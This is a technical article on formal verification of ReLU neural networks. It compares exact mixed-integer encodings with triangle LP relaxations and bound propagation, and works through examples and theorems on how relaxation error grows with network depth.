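# Linear relaxation and exact integer encoding in neural network verification: how precision changes with depth

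## The verification problem and its two encodings

Neural network verification is the study of methods for proving that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The networks considered here pass an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum. The most common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such sum together with its activation function, and the depth of the network is the number of layers.

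Ordinary testing runs the network on many inputs and checks the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that the input space is effectively infinite, so no amount of testing covers it. A verifier has to reason about the whole set of inputs at once, which requires a mathematical description of the network. A ReLU network can be described exactly, using one yes-or-no variable for every neuron whose state is uncertain, or in a relaxed form that lets those variables take fractional values. The relaxed version takes far less computation to solve, but it admits combinations of values that the network can never produce, and this excess can make a true property impossible to prove. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so there is reason to suspect that the excess grows with depth.

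### Local robustness as a minimisation

Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that no adversarial example exists close to a given image. An adversarial example is an image that has been altered too slightly to notice but still changes the classifier's answer.

To state this precisely, let v₀ be an image of class c, let ε be the perturbation radius, and let the allowed region contain every image v in which no pixel differs from v₀ by more than ε. The network computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at v₀ if, everywhere in the region, the score of class c exceeds the score of every other class j. For each rival class j we can define the margin

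m(v) = score of c at v − score of j at v

and look for its minimum over the region. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust at v₀. If it is negative for some rival, the image that attains it is an adversarial example. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes and therefore nine such problems per image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, treat the subtraction as one more linear layer at the end of the network, which turns verification into the task of minimising a single output.

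A verifier seldom needs the exact minimum. If it shows that the margin is at least 0.3 throughout the region, the network is robust against that rival, whether the true minimum is 0.3 or 2. A lower bound of −0.3 is inconclusive, because the true minimum could be −0.3 or 0.5. The relaxation gap is the distance between the bound from a relaxation and the true minimum. Whether a gap prevents a proof depends on how large the true minimum is. A gap of 0.8 prevents one when the true minimum is 0.5, because the bound is then −0.3, but not when the true minimum is 1, because the bound is then 0.2.

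### The exact encoding

Only the ReLUs in this minimisation need special treatment, because everything else is already linear. The region is a set of linear inequalities on the pixels, and the weighted sums are linear equations.

Write x for the value of a neuron before ReLU and y for its value afterwards. Suppose that we have proved limits L ≤ x ≤ U that hold for every allowed input; these are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If U ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and y = 0. If L ≥ 0, it is always on and y = x. Both cases are plain linear equations, so a stable neuron of either kind enters the model exactly and needs no additional variable. The difficulty is confined to unstable neurons, those with L < 0 < U. For each of them the exact encoding introduces a binary variable a and four inequalities:

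y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ U·a,  y ≤ x − L(1 − a),  with a in {0, 1}.

Checking both values of a shows why this works. When a = 0, the constraint y ≤ U·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 fixes y at 0. The constraint y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0, which is the off state. The remaining constraint, y ≤ x − L, holds because x is never below L. When a = 1, the constraint y ≤ x − L(1 − a) becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x fixes y at x. The constraint y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0, which is the on state, and y ≤ U already holds. At x = 0, both values of a are allowed and give y = 0.

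Linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers form a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. The formal encoding of entire networks in this way goes back to Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They stated a theorem, with a proof sketch, that some input from one set can lead to an output in another exactly when the corresponding program has a solution. Their constraints contain a single "sufficiently large" constant M where the version above has U and −L. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron, which is the form given above. Both are big-M formulations, and Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, list ten papers that apply such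 formulations to ReLU networks.

Stable neurons can greatly reduce the number of binary variables. One of the convolutional networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, trained to be robust on the MNIST handwritten digits, has 4,804 ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, the bounds left about 121 of them unstable on average, so some 97 per cent needed no binary variable. The number of unstable neurons depends on training as well as size. A network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead, had about 546.

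### From the binary variable to the triangle

The linear programming (LP) relaxation keeps the four inequalities and replaces "a in {0, 1}" with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. All variables are now continuous, so the problem is a linear program. The variable a no longer indicates the neuron's state, and we can eliminate it to find which values of x and y the relaxation permits.

The constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 do not contain a and stay as they are. The other two limit y from above. For a fixed x, the value y is admissible if some a between 0 and 1 satisfies both

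y ≤ U·a  and  y ≤ x − L + L·a.

Since U is positive, U·a rises as a increases. Since L is negative, x − L + L·a falls. The largest y that satisfies both inequalities therefore occurs where the two expressions are equal:

U·a = x − L + L·a,  which gives  a = (x − L)/(U − L).

This value lies between 0 and 1 because x lies between L and U, so the choice is permitted. Substituting it into U·a gives the upper limit

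y ≤ U(x − L)/(U − L).

The line through (L, 0) and (U, U), together with y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between L and U, and the triangle relaxation is named after it.

When L = −1 and U = 1, the upper limit becomes y ≤ (x + 1)/2. The relaxation matches ReLU at both ends, allowing only y = 0 at x = −1 and only y = 1 at x = 1. They differ most at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5. It reaches 0.5 by setting a = 0.5, which means the neuron is half on. In general, the largest error is −L·U/(U − L), at x = 0. Doubling the bounds to −2 and 2 doubles this error to 1.

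Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, defined the same region directly, writing the three inequalities as a linear approximation of each ReLU without first introducing a binary variable. He used them to rule out large parts of the search. Tjeng and colleagues noted that relaxing their encoding gives the same constraints. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call the equivalence folklore and prove it explicitly, using the elimination above.

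The equivalence holds only if the MILP uses the same L and U as the triangle. With the single constant M, the same elimination gives y ≤ (x + M)/2. If the true bounds are −1 and 1 but M = 10, the relaxation permits y up to 5 at x = 0, while the triangle permits only 0.5. The integer solutions are unchanged because M is still large enough for the exact encoding to be correct, but the relaxation is nearly useless. Even milder loosening can greatly increase solve time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the two separate bounds of each neuron with one symmetric constant, the mean time per image on the 4,804-ReLU network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

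For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is exact for any linear objective. A linear function attains its minimum over a triangle at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph of ReLU. The relaxation gap arises only when several neurons interact.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

Both encodings require the bounds L and U for each neuron, which depend on all the layers before it. Verifiers therefore compute the bounds one layer at a time. They bound the first layer, use those bounds to encode its ReLUs, use that encoding to bound the second layer, and so on.

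Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower bound, then applies ReLU to both results. Tjeng and colleagues observe that this method is exact in the first layer because the pixels vary independently. It is inexact in deeper layers because their inputs depend on the same pixels and so do not vary independently.

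A small example shows the loss. Liao and colleagues consider two inputs v₁ and v₂, each between −1 and 1, that feed two neurons with pre-activation values x₁ = v₁ + v₂ and x₂ = v₁ − v₂. Both x₁ and x₂ range from −2 to 2, so the outputs y₁ and y₂ each range from 0 to 2. We want to know how large the sum s = y₁ + y₂ can become.

- Interval arithmetic gives 2 + 2 = 4. To reach it, x₁ = 2 would require v₂ = 1 while x₂ = 2 would require v₂ = −1.
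- The LP relaxation limits each output to y ≤ (x + 2)/2. Adding the two limits gives s ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 = v₁ + 2, which is at most 3.
- The exact maximum is 2, attained for instance at v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.

The error carries into the next layer. Suppose a neuron there has the pre-activation value 2.5 − s. This value never falls below 0.5, so the neuron is always on and needs neither a binary variable nor a triangle. But the linear program gives a lower bound of −0.5, and interval arithmetic gives −1.5. With either method, the verifier must treat a stable neuron as unstable, and interval arithmetic also produces a larger triangle.

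Bounding each neuron with linear programming requires solving two linear programs, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it. Ehlers did this after a first pass with interval arithmetic, then rebuilt the approximation with the tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues solved fewer linear programs by using them only for neurons whose sign was still undetermined after interval arithmetic.

Fast bound propagation algorithms, of which CROWN and DeepPoly are the best known, fall between these two methods. Zhang and colleagues describe such an algorithm as working backwards from the output, maintaining a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of one layer's outputs. If an output y has a negative coefficient in that bound, the algorithm replaces y with its upper limit, the sloping line U(x − L)/(U − L). If the coefficient is positive, it replaces y with a lower limit. It then writes each x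 as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats these steps until only the pixels remain. The minimum of a linear function over a box has a closed formula, so the algorithm needs no LP solver, and the computation suits graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues put the speedup over off-the-shelf solvers at two to three orders of magnitude.

The algorithm loses precision because it uses only one lower limit per neuron, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, where the triangle has both. Huchette and colleagues explain that with two lower limits at each neuron, the number of inequalities to propagate would grow exponentially from layer to layer. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the limit that leaves the smaller area, which is y ≥ x when U is greater than −L and y ≥ 0 when U is smaller. In the example above, the two areas are equal, so this rule allows either limit. An algorithm that used y ≥ x for both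 neurons would conclude that s ≥ x₁ + x₂ = 2v₁ ≥ −2, although the linear program proves s ≥ 0.

Interval arithmetic also proves s ≥ 0 in this case, so bound propagation is not tighter at every neuron, though it is usually much tighter across several layers. Neither method can give tighter bounds than the full linear program built on the same pre-activation bounds, since both use only part of the information in the triangles. When a fast verifier fails in an experiment, the cause may therefore be the triangle relaxation or the shortcut the verifier used instead of solving the linear program.

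### What the two encodings cost

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Ehlers remarks that the simplex method is often faster in practice, although its worst case is exponential. Modern architectures regularly contain millions of neurons, however, and Huchette and colleagues judge that off-the-shelf solvers cannot handle the resulting linear programs, which is the main reason bound propagation is popular.

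Exact verification is harder in principle. Zhang and colleagues, citing *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), describe it as NP-complete in general. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The worst case is exponential because the encoding has a binary variable for each unstable neuron. Once we fix every binary variable at 0 or 1, only a linear program is left. With K unstable neurons, there are 2ᴷ ways to fix the variables, so solving 2ᴷ linear programs is always enough, as Liao and colleagues note. Ten unstable neurons give 1,024 linear programs, twenty give more than a million, and the 121 in the MNIST network above would give about 2.7 × 10³⁶.

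Good solvers stay far below this figure on favourable problems. On that same network, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues examined, on average, fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image. Such solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each with a relaxation and discards those already proved. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice may call the simplex method exponentially often. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, instead extends the simplex method to handle ReLU constraints directly and splits a neuron into cases only when it must, though its worst case is still exponential.

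### Proofs, attacks and the true robust fraction

A verifier can return one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. The LP relaxation gives a sound verifier because its region contains every set of values the network can produce, so its minimum is never higher than the network's true minimum. It is not complete, because a negative bound leaves the question open. The MILP is both sound and complete, given enough time.

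Completeness and soundness are both limited in practice. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its problems, although it can resolve more with more time. Soundness assumes exact arithmetic. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that rounding in the solver can make an unsafe output appear unreachable, and they build a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in most of their experiments, into the constraints that link the layers.

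Researchers usually summarise a verifier's performance by the certified fraction, the share of test inputs for which it proves robustness. If the verifier is sound, this is a lower limit on the share of inputs at which the network is robust. An attack is an algorithm that searches the allowed region for an adversarial example, typically by following the gradient of the scores. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. The share of inputs that survive the attack is therefore an upper limit on the robust share.

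The gap between the share of images that withstand attack and the share that a verifier can certify as robust can be wide. Liao and colleagues tested an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.026. Attacks failed on 90 per cent of the images, while α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, certified 40 per cent with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Neither method determined whether the network was robust on the remaining half of the images.

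An exact verifier that finishes on every input closes the interval between the lower and upper bounds on the error and shows how far each was from the true value. On the 4,804-ReLU network at ε = 0.1, a strong gradient attack had found errors on 4.11 per cent of the test images, including those the network misclassified without any perturbation. The best earlier certificate, derived from a linear program, guaranteed only that the error was at most 5.82 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact figure, 4.38 per cent. The attack had therefore missed errors on 0.27 per cent of the images, and the certificate had failed to prove robustness for 1.44 per cent on which the network was robust.

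## Which dependencies the linear program keeps and which it drops

The LP relaxation keeps the linear equations that connect each layer to the next. Shmuel and Katz (2026) write out the whole program in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, and every pre-activation value in it equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, exactly as in the network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that these equations cause no loss of precision, and every relaxation they consider except interval arithmetic uses them. The common shorthand for the LP relaxation's weakness, that it "loses interlayer dependencies", is therefore wrong if taken literally to mean that the program handles each layer in isolation.

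Because of these equations, fixing a value in a late layer restricts the values that earlier layers can take. Tjeng and colleagues explain that when the linear program bounds a neuron, it considers every neuron that feeds into it, however far back, and relaxes only the integer constraints, whereas interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of the values in the layer immediately before. This is why interval arithmetic gave the looser bound in the earlier example with x₁ = v₁ + v₂ and x₂ = v₁ − v₂.

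The relaxation drops the exact link between a neuron's input and its output, and the triangle allows a range of outputs instead. As a result, the program also no longer requires the on and off states of different neurons to be jointly possible.

Some researchers use the phrase "inter-layer dependencies" in a narrower, correct sense. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) write that existing relaxations do not exploit these dependencies, by which they mean products of a value in one layer with a value in the next. The LP relaxation has no variables for such products.

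### Dependencies within a layer and between layers

The smallest network that shows a loss of precision within one layer comes from Mao and colleagues. Two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for an input x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. The linear program keeps the constraint that both neurons have the same pre-activation value but drops the constraint that equal inputs produce equal outputs. At x = 0, each neuron's triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1/2, so one neuron can output 1/2 while the other outputs 0, and the bounds on the difference are −1/2 and 1/2. The dropped constraint is a within-layer dependency, a restriction on the joint values of neurons in one layer that follows from their shared inputs. A relaxation that describes both neurons together gives exactly 0.

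*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows the same loss geometrically, using two neurons with pre-activation values v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, where both inputs range from −1 to 1. When v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, the pre-activation values are 1 and 0, and so are the network's outputs. The linear program allows the first output to be anywhere from 1 to 1.5 and the second anywhere from 0 to 1. The permitted pairs fill a rectangle because the LP relaxation treats a layer's outputs as independent of one another once the inputs are fixed.

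However, the rectangle moves as the inputs change, which preserves part of the dependency. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the same distinction in an appendix.

The paper explains that its relaxations use the correlations between neurons in one layer to bound later layers, but take each neuron's lower and upper limits individually. Liu and colleagues conclude that the triangle is not the tightest convex relaxation of a layer with several neurons.

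Other restrictions link neurons in different layers. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, define a dependency as a rule by which one neuron's on or off state determines another's. In their example, two first-layer neurons output p, between 0 and 2, and q, between 0 and 1. A second-layer neuron has pre-activation p − q, which ranges from −1 to 2, so that neuron is unstable. But if the neuron that outputs q is off, then q = 0 and p − q cannot be negative, so the second-layer neuron must be on.

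Each such rule forbids one of the four combinations of two neurons' states, so it excludes a quarter of all on/off patterns. Botoeva and colleagues also prove that any pattern that satisfies all the rules between consecutive layers satisfies every rule between layers further apart. They add such rules to a MILP solver to shorten its search.

In the exact encoding, the rules follow from the linear equations and the requirement that each binary variable is 0 or 1. The encoding does not need to state them separately, and none of its constraints contains more than one binary variable. The linear program also allows values between 0 and 1. When a variable equals 0.5, for example, its neuron is neither on nor off, so a rule that begins "if this neuron is off" no longer restricts anything.

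A dependency between layers can also involve values instead of states. A later layer should receive only combinations of values that the earlier layer can produce, but a convex relaxation may admit others.

### A network whose output is always zero

A network with three unstable neurons shows both losses and lets us measure them separately. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and the neurons' outputs are

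a = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(−x),  d = ReLU(a − b).

Here a, b and d are outputs, not binary variables. The network's output is f = a − d. Because a is never negative, ReLU(a) = a and the second layer passes a on unchanged.

If x is positive, then a = x and b = 0. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x. In both cases a − b = x, so d = ReLU(x) = a and f = 0. Any nonzero value within a method's bounds on f is therefore an error introduced by that method.

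| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 | 1 |
| LP relaxation | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best joint convex hull of each layer | 0 | 1/2 |
| Binary variables for a and b only | −1/2 | 0 |
| Binary variable for d only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Binary variables for a, b and d | 0 | 0 |

Interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 and 1 for both a and b, so a − b lies between −1 and 1 and d between 0 and 1. Because it treats a and d as unrelated, it gives bounds of −1 and 1 for a − d.

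The three pre-activation values, x, −x and a − b, all range from −1 to 1. These bounds are exact, so loose bounds play no part in what follows. The triangles are

max(0, x) ≤ a ≤ (1 + x)/2,
max(0, −x) ≤ b ≤ (1 − x)/2,
max(0, a − b) ≤ d ≤ (1 + a − b)/2.

The linear program maximises f = a − d by setting d to its smallest allowed value, max(0, a − b), which gives f = min(a, b). Adding the upper limits on a and b gives a + b ≤ 1, so f is at most 1/2. The program reaches this value at x = 0, with a = b = 1/2 and d = 0.

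The linear program minimises f by setting d to its largest allowed value, (1 + a − b)/2, which gives f = (a + b − 1)/2. Neither a nor b can be negative, so the minimum is −1/2, at x = 0 with a = b = 0 and d = 1/2.

### What a joint description of each layer repairs

The tightest possible layerwise relaxation replaces the separate triangles with the layer's joint convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all of the layer's input-output pairs. Each layer's hull is computed over the hull of the layer before.

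As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (a, b) moves in a straight line from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then in another to (1, 0). The hull of this path is the triangle with those three points as corners. At the corners, d equals 0, 0 and 1, the same values as a. Since ReLU is convex, d cannot exceed the linear function that matches it at the corners, which is a. The hull of the second layer therefore includes the constraint d ≤ a, which gives f ≥ 0 and removes all the error in the lower bound.

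The separate triangle for d misses this constraint because it uses a and b only through a − b. It allows d = 1/2 at a − b = 0 because that point is halfway between two points the network can reach, d = 0 at a − b = −1 and d = 1 at a − b = 1. Since a is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, averaging them also gives a = 1/2, and f = a − d would still be 0. But the linear program can combine d = 1/2 with a = 0, which gives f = −1/2. It loses the dependency between d and the copy of a that passes through the same layer.

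The upper bound stays at 1/2. The network reaches (a, b) = (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1, so any convex region that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, a = b = 1/2. No input produces this midpoint, because a and b are never both positive. The second layer computes d = ReLU(1/2 − 1/2) = 0 exactly, which gives f = 1/2. The error comes entirely from the impossible combination of a and b in the first layer, so the missing restriction is a between-layer dependency.

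Mao and colleagues give an example of the same failure with two inputs. The first part of their network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never the midpoint (1, 1). The rest computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the output (u₁, u₂). The true minimum is 1, but the value at the midpoint is 0. A sound relaxation of each later layer must allow every input in the region passed to it, including the midpoint, so no layerwise relaxation can prove a lower bound above 0. They also prove a general theorem that errors of this type can be arbitrarily large.

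### What the binary variables restore

Suppose we give binary variables to a and b but leave d relaxed. The first layer is then exact, so a − b = x and the midpoint is no longer feasible. The triangle for d becomes max(0, x) ≤ d ≤ (1 + x)/2. Its lower limit equals a, so f cannot be positive. But at x = 0, d can still be 1/2 while a is 0, so the lower bound remains −1/2.

Using a binary variable for d alone makes d exactly max(0, a − b), and f is again the smaller of a and b. f cannot be negative, but the first layer still allows a = b = 1/2, so the upper bound is 1/2. These are the same bounds that the joint hulls give.

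With all three binary variables, the encoding allows only states the network can reach. At x = 0, every pre-activation value is 0, so the on/off states are ambiguous. For any other x, only two of the three neurons' eight on/off patterns occur. Either a and d are on and b is off, or a and d are off and b is on. Both patterns give f = 0.

### How the error accumulates with depth

To see how depth matters, we can repeat a step that should change nothing. Let u₀ = x, again between −1 and 1, and let

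uₖ₊₁ = ReLU(uₖ) − ReLU(−uₖ).

Each step returns its input, as the difference a − b did above, so uₖ = x at every depth and the output uₖ − x is always 0. The network carries x forward through a neuron that computes ReLU(x + 1). This neuron is stable because x + 1 is never negative, so subtracting 1 at the end recovers x exactly, even in the linear program.

For a given value u at one step, the linear program obtains the largest value at the next by taking the upper limit of ReLU(u) and the lower limit of ReLU(−u):

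(1 + u)/2 − max(0, −u).

This equals (1 + u)/2 when u ≥ 0 and (1 + 3u)/2 when u ≤ 0. Both formulas increase with u, so taking the largest value at every step also gives the largest final value. We then choose the starting point x that maximises uₖ − x.

- With one step, the best start is x = 0. The program can raise u₁ to 1/2, so the error is 1/2.
- With two steps, the best start is x = −1/3. The values can then be −1/3, 0 and 1/2, and the error is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.
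- With three steps, x = −1/3 is again best. The values continue to 3/4, and the error is 3/4 + 1/3 = 13/12.

The pattern has a simple form. While u is negative, each step multiplies its distance from −1 by 3/2. Once u is at least 0, each step halves its distance from 1. A start at x = −1 + (2/3)ʲ therefore reaches 0 after j steps, and the remaining k − j steps bring it to 1 − (1/2)ᵏ⁻ʲ. The error is

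2 − (2/3)ʲ − (1/2)ᵏ⁻ʲ,

and the LP maximum is the largest of these values for j from 0 to k. It is about 1.45 for five steps and 1.85 for ten. As k grows, we can let both j and k − j grow, so the maximum tends to 2. By symmetry, the LP minimum tends to −2.

Interval arithmetic gives bounds of −2 and 2 at every depth because it treats uₖ and x as unrelated numbers between −1 and 1. In a long chain, the linear program's bounds are therefore hardly tighter than these, even though the program contains every linear equation between the layers.

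This growth can make verification fail. Suppose a classifier's margin is 1 − (uₖ − x), which is always 1. The linear program proves a lower bound of 1/2 with one step and 1/6 with two, both enough to certify robustness. With three steps the bound is −1/12, which is too low to certify robustness even though the margin is still 1.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes two ways a relaxation loses precision. It loses a little at each unstable neuron, and loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers even looser. Only the loss at unstable neurons occurs in this chain, because the pre-activation bounds are exactly −1 and 1 at every step.

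Joint hulls would remove the error completely. The true outputs at each step satisfy ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. This equation is linear, so it also holds for every average of true outputs, and therefore throughout the joint hull. The relaxation then has uₖ₊₁ = uₖ at each step and proves that the output is 0 at any depth. The error can therefore grow with depth solely because the linear equations pass forward losses from within layers, even when no dependency between layers is missing.

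Binary variables also tighten the LP bounds on the chain, but only one step at a time. If we encode both neurons of one step exactly, that step returns its input and the chain behaves as if it were one step shorter, so the LP maximum for three steps falls from 13/12 to 5/6. Making both bounds exact this way takes two binary variables at every step. Adding the equation ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u at each step also makes them exact, without any binary variables.

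## What theorems establish about layer-by-layer relaxation

Joint hulls removed all the error in the chain above, but they left an error of 1/2 in the three-neuron network whose output is always zero. Mao and colleagues proved that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Their theorem applies to every layerwise relaxation, including the LP relaxation, because none is tighter than joint hulls.

### Splitting the network at a hidden layer

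The proof generalises the midpoint argument from the previous section. It splits the network in two at a hidden layer and lets S be the set of values that the first part can produce. The relaxation allows every point in the convex hull of S as an input to the second part, so the relaxed minimum is at most the second part's minimum over that hull, even if the relaxation represents the second part exactly.

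It remains to find a network for which the hull does harm. Take one input x between −1 and 1, and let the first layer output u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1). The second part computes

f = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|,

where T is any positive number and each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. On the path, f never falls below T. The midpoint between the two ends of the path, (1, 1/2), lies in the hull, and there f = 0. If f were a classifier's margin, the network would be robust with a margin of at least T, and no layerwise relaxation could certify it.

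This theorem alone is weaker than it sounds because T multiplies the whole output. The true output runs from T to 3T, so an error of T is always half the range. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about relative error, the width of the relaxation's output interval divided by the width of the true one. Here the first layer outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and the second part approximates a large multiple of u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1). This product is zero for every pair the first layer can produce and positive inside the hull. The true interval is then at most 1 wide, while the relaxed interval can be arbitrarily wide. The proof takes the second part from a general approximation theorem and does not bound the size of that part. The always-zero network is a simpler case of the same failure, because its true interval has zero width and multiplying the output by a constant can enlarge the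 error of 1/2.

The network with the absolute values has only two hidden layers. With a single hidden layer, joint hulls are always exact, because the output is a linear function of the layer's inputs and outputs, and a linear function attains its extremes over a hull at points the network can produce. The theorem therefore shows that exactness can fail once a network has two hidden layers, but it does not describe how the error changes as more layers are added.

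### Relaxations that span several layers

A natural remedy is to relax several consecutive layers together. Taking the convex hull of the entire network at once is exact, for the same reason as with one hidden layer, but computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fixed share of the layers, even 99 per cent, is enough to guarantee exactness.

The construction starts from a two-part network like the one above and inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged between the two parts. If the original parts have six layers in total and each relaxation window covers half the network's depth, inserting eight layers gives a 14-layer network with seven-layer windows, so no window reaches from the first part to the second. If each window covers 90 per cent of the depth, the construction needs 64 inserted layers, giving a 70-layer network with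 63-layer windows. In both cases the relaxation again admits the full hull of S at the input to the second part.

The inserted layers do nothing, and a verifier that detected them could delete them before starting. The theorem rules out a guarantee that depends only on the share of layers covered. It does not establish how much a window of two or three layers would help on a network without these inserted layers.

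### An earlier version with the opposite conclusion

The first version of the paper, titled *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation*, claimed that layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds for every ReLU network if it treats enough neurons of each layer jointly. It called this the first positive result on the completeness of convex relaxations and concluded that verifiers would no longer need branch and bound for exact bounds. The current version proves this claim false.

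The original argument relied on a false lemma, that ReLU networks map convex polytopes (convex regions with flat faces) to convex polytopes. If the lemma were true, the set of a layer's outputs would equal its convex hull, so taking the hull would add no impossible points. The first layer of the always-zero network is a counterexample. The inputs to its two ReLUs, x and −x, form a straight line segment, but the outputs form a path with a right-angled bend.

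The proof of the lemma goes wrong at the ReLU step. It assumes that the outputs satisfy the same inequalities as the inputs and are also nonnegative. In this example the inputs sum to zero, so the outputs would also have to sum to zero, leaving (0, 0) as the only possible output.

The current version keeps the sound part of the argument, which is that joint hulls give exact bounds if the set of reachable values is a convex polytope after every layer. When this condition fails, a verifier can split the input region into pieces that each satisfy it and bound them separately. Case splitting is therefore necessary again, although a tighter relaxation may need fewer cases.

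### Hard functions and unfavourable networks

Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and poor on another. The function f in the proof above is a good example. Written directly in terms of x, it is

f = T + 2T·ReLU(−x) + 4T·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which is a network with one hidden layer and two neurons. The ordinary LP relaxation bounds this version exactly. Neither ReLU can be negative, so f is at least T. The upper limits of the two triangles are (1 − x)/2 and (x + 1)/4, and substituting them gives T + T(1 − x) + T(x + 1) = 3T, the true maximum. A function that defeats every layerwise relaxation in one network thus causes no difficulty for the weakest linear program in another.

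In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks Under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study which functions can be computed by at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, and require the lower and upper bounds to be exact on every box of inputs.

The absolute value |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds this sum between 0 and 2, although its true maximum is 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for |x| has exact interval bounds, so rewriting the network does not help.

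The function |x| can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) or as −x + 2·ReLU(x). Bound propagation that always uses the lower limit y ≥ 0 for a ReLU output y is exact on the first network. On the second, it replaces the ReLU with 0 and obtains a lower bound of −1. The method's precision therefore depends on which network computes the function. The linear program uses y ≥ x as well as y ≥ 0 and is exact on both networks.

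Baader and colleagues prove the following results for functions of one input. "Yes" means that every function of the type has some network with exact bounds.

| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
| Bound propagation with one fixed lower limit | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| LP relaxation | Yes | Yes | Left open |
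| Joint hull of each layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The LP relaxation and bound propagation have the same entries, but they differ in how many networks they analyze exactly. At each bend of a convex function, a one-layer network can use a ReLU that opens to the left or to the right, so a function with k bends has 2ᵏ such networks. The LP relaxation is exact on all of them. Bound propagation with the fixed lower bound y ≥ 0 is exact only on the one in which every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum.

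### Why the maximum of two inputs is impossible

The linear program is more limited when the function has two inputs. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation on every box, even though the function is convex and monotone and its true range on any box can be computed from its values at two corners.

The proof assumes that such a network exists and examines it near the diagonal x₁ = x₂. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the diagonal there must therefore be a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly at x₁ = x₂. Within that neighbourhood, the proof replaces the layers one by one, without loosening the triangle bounds, until a single ReLU remains. Only one network of the remaining form computes the maximum:

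max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

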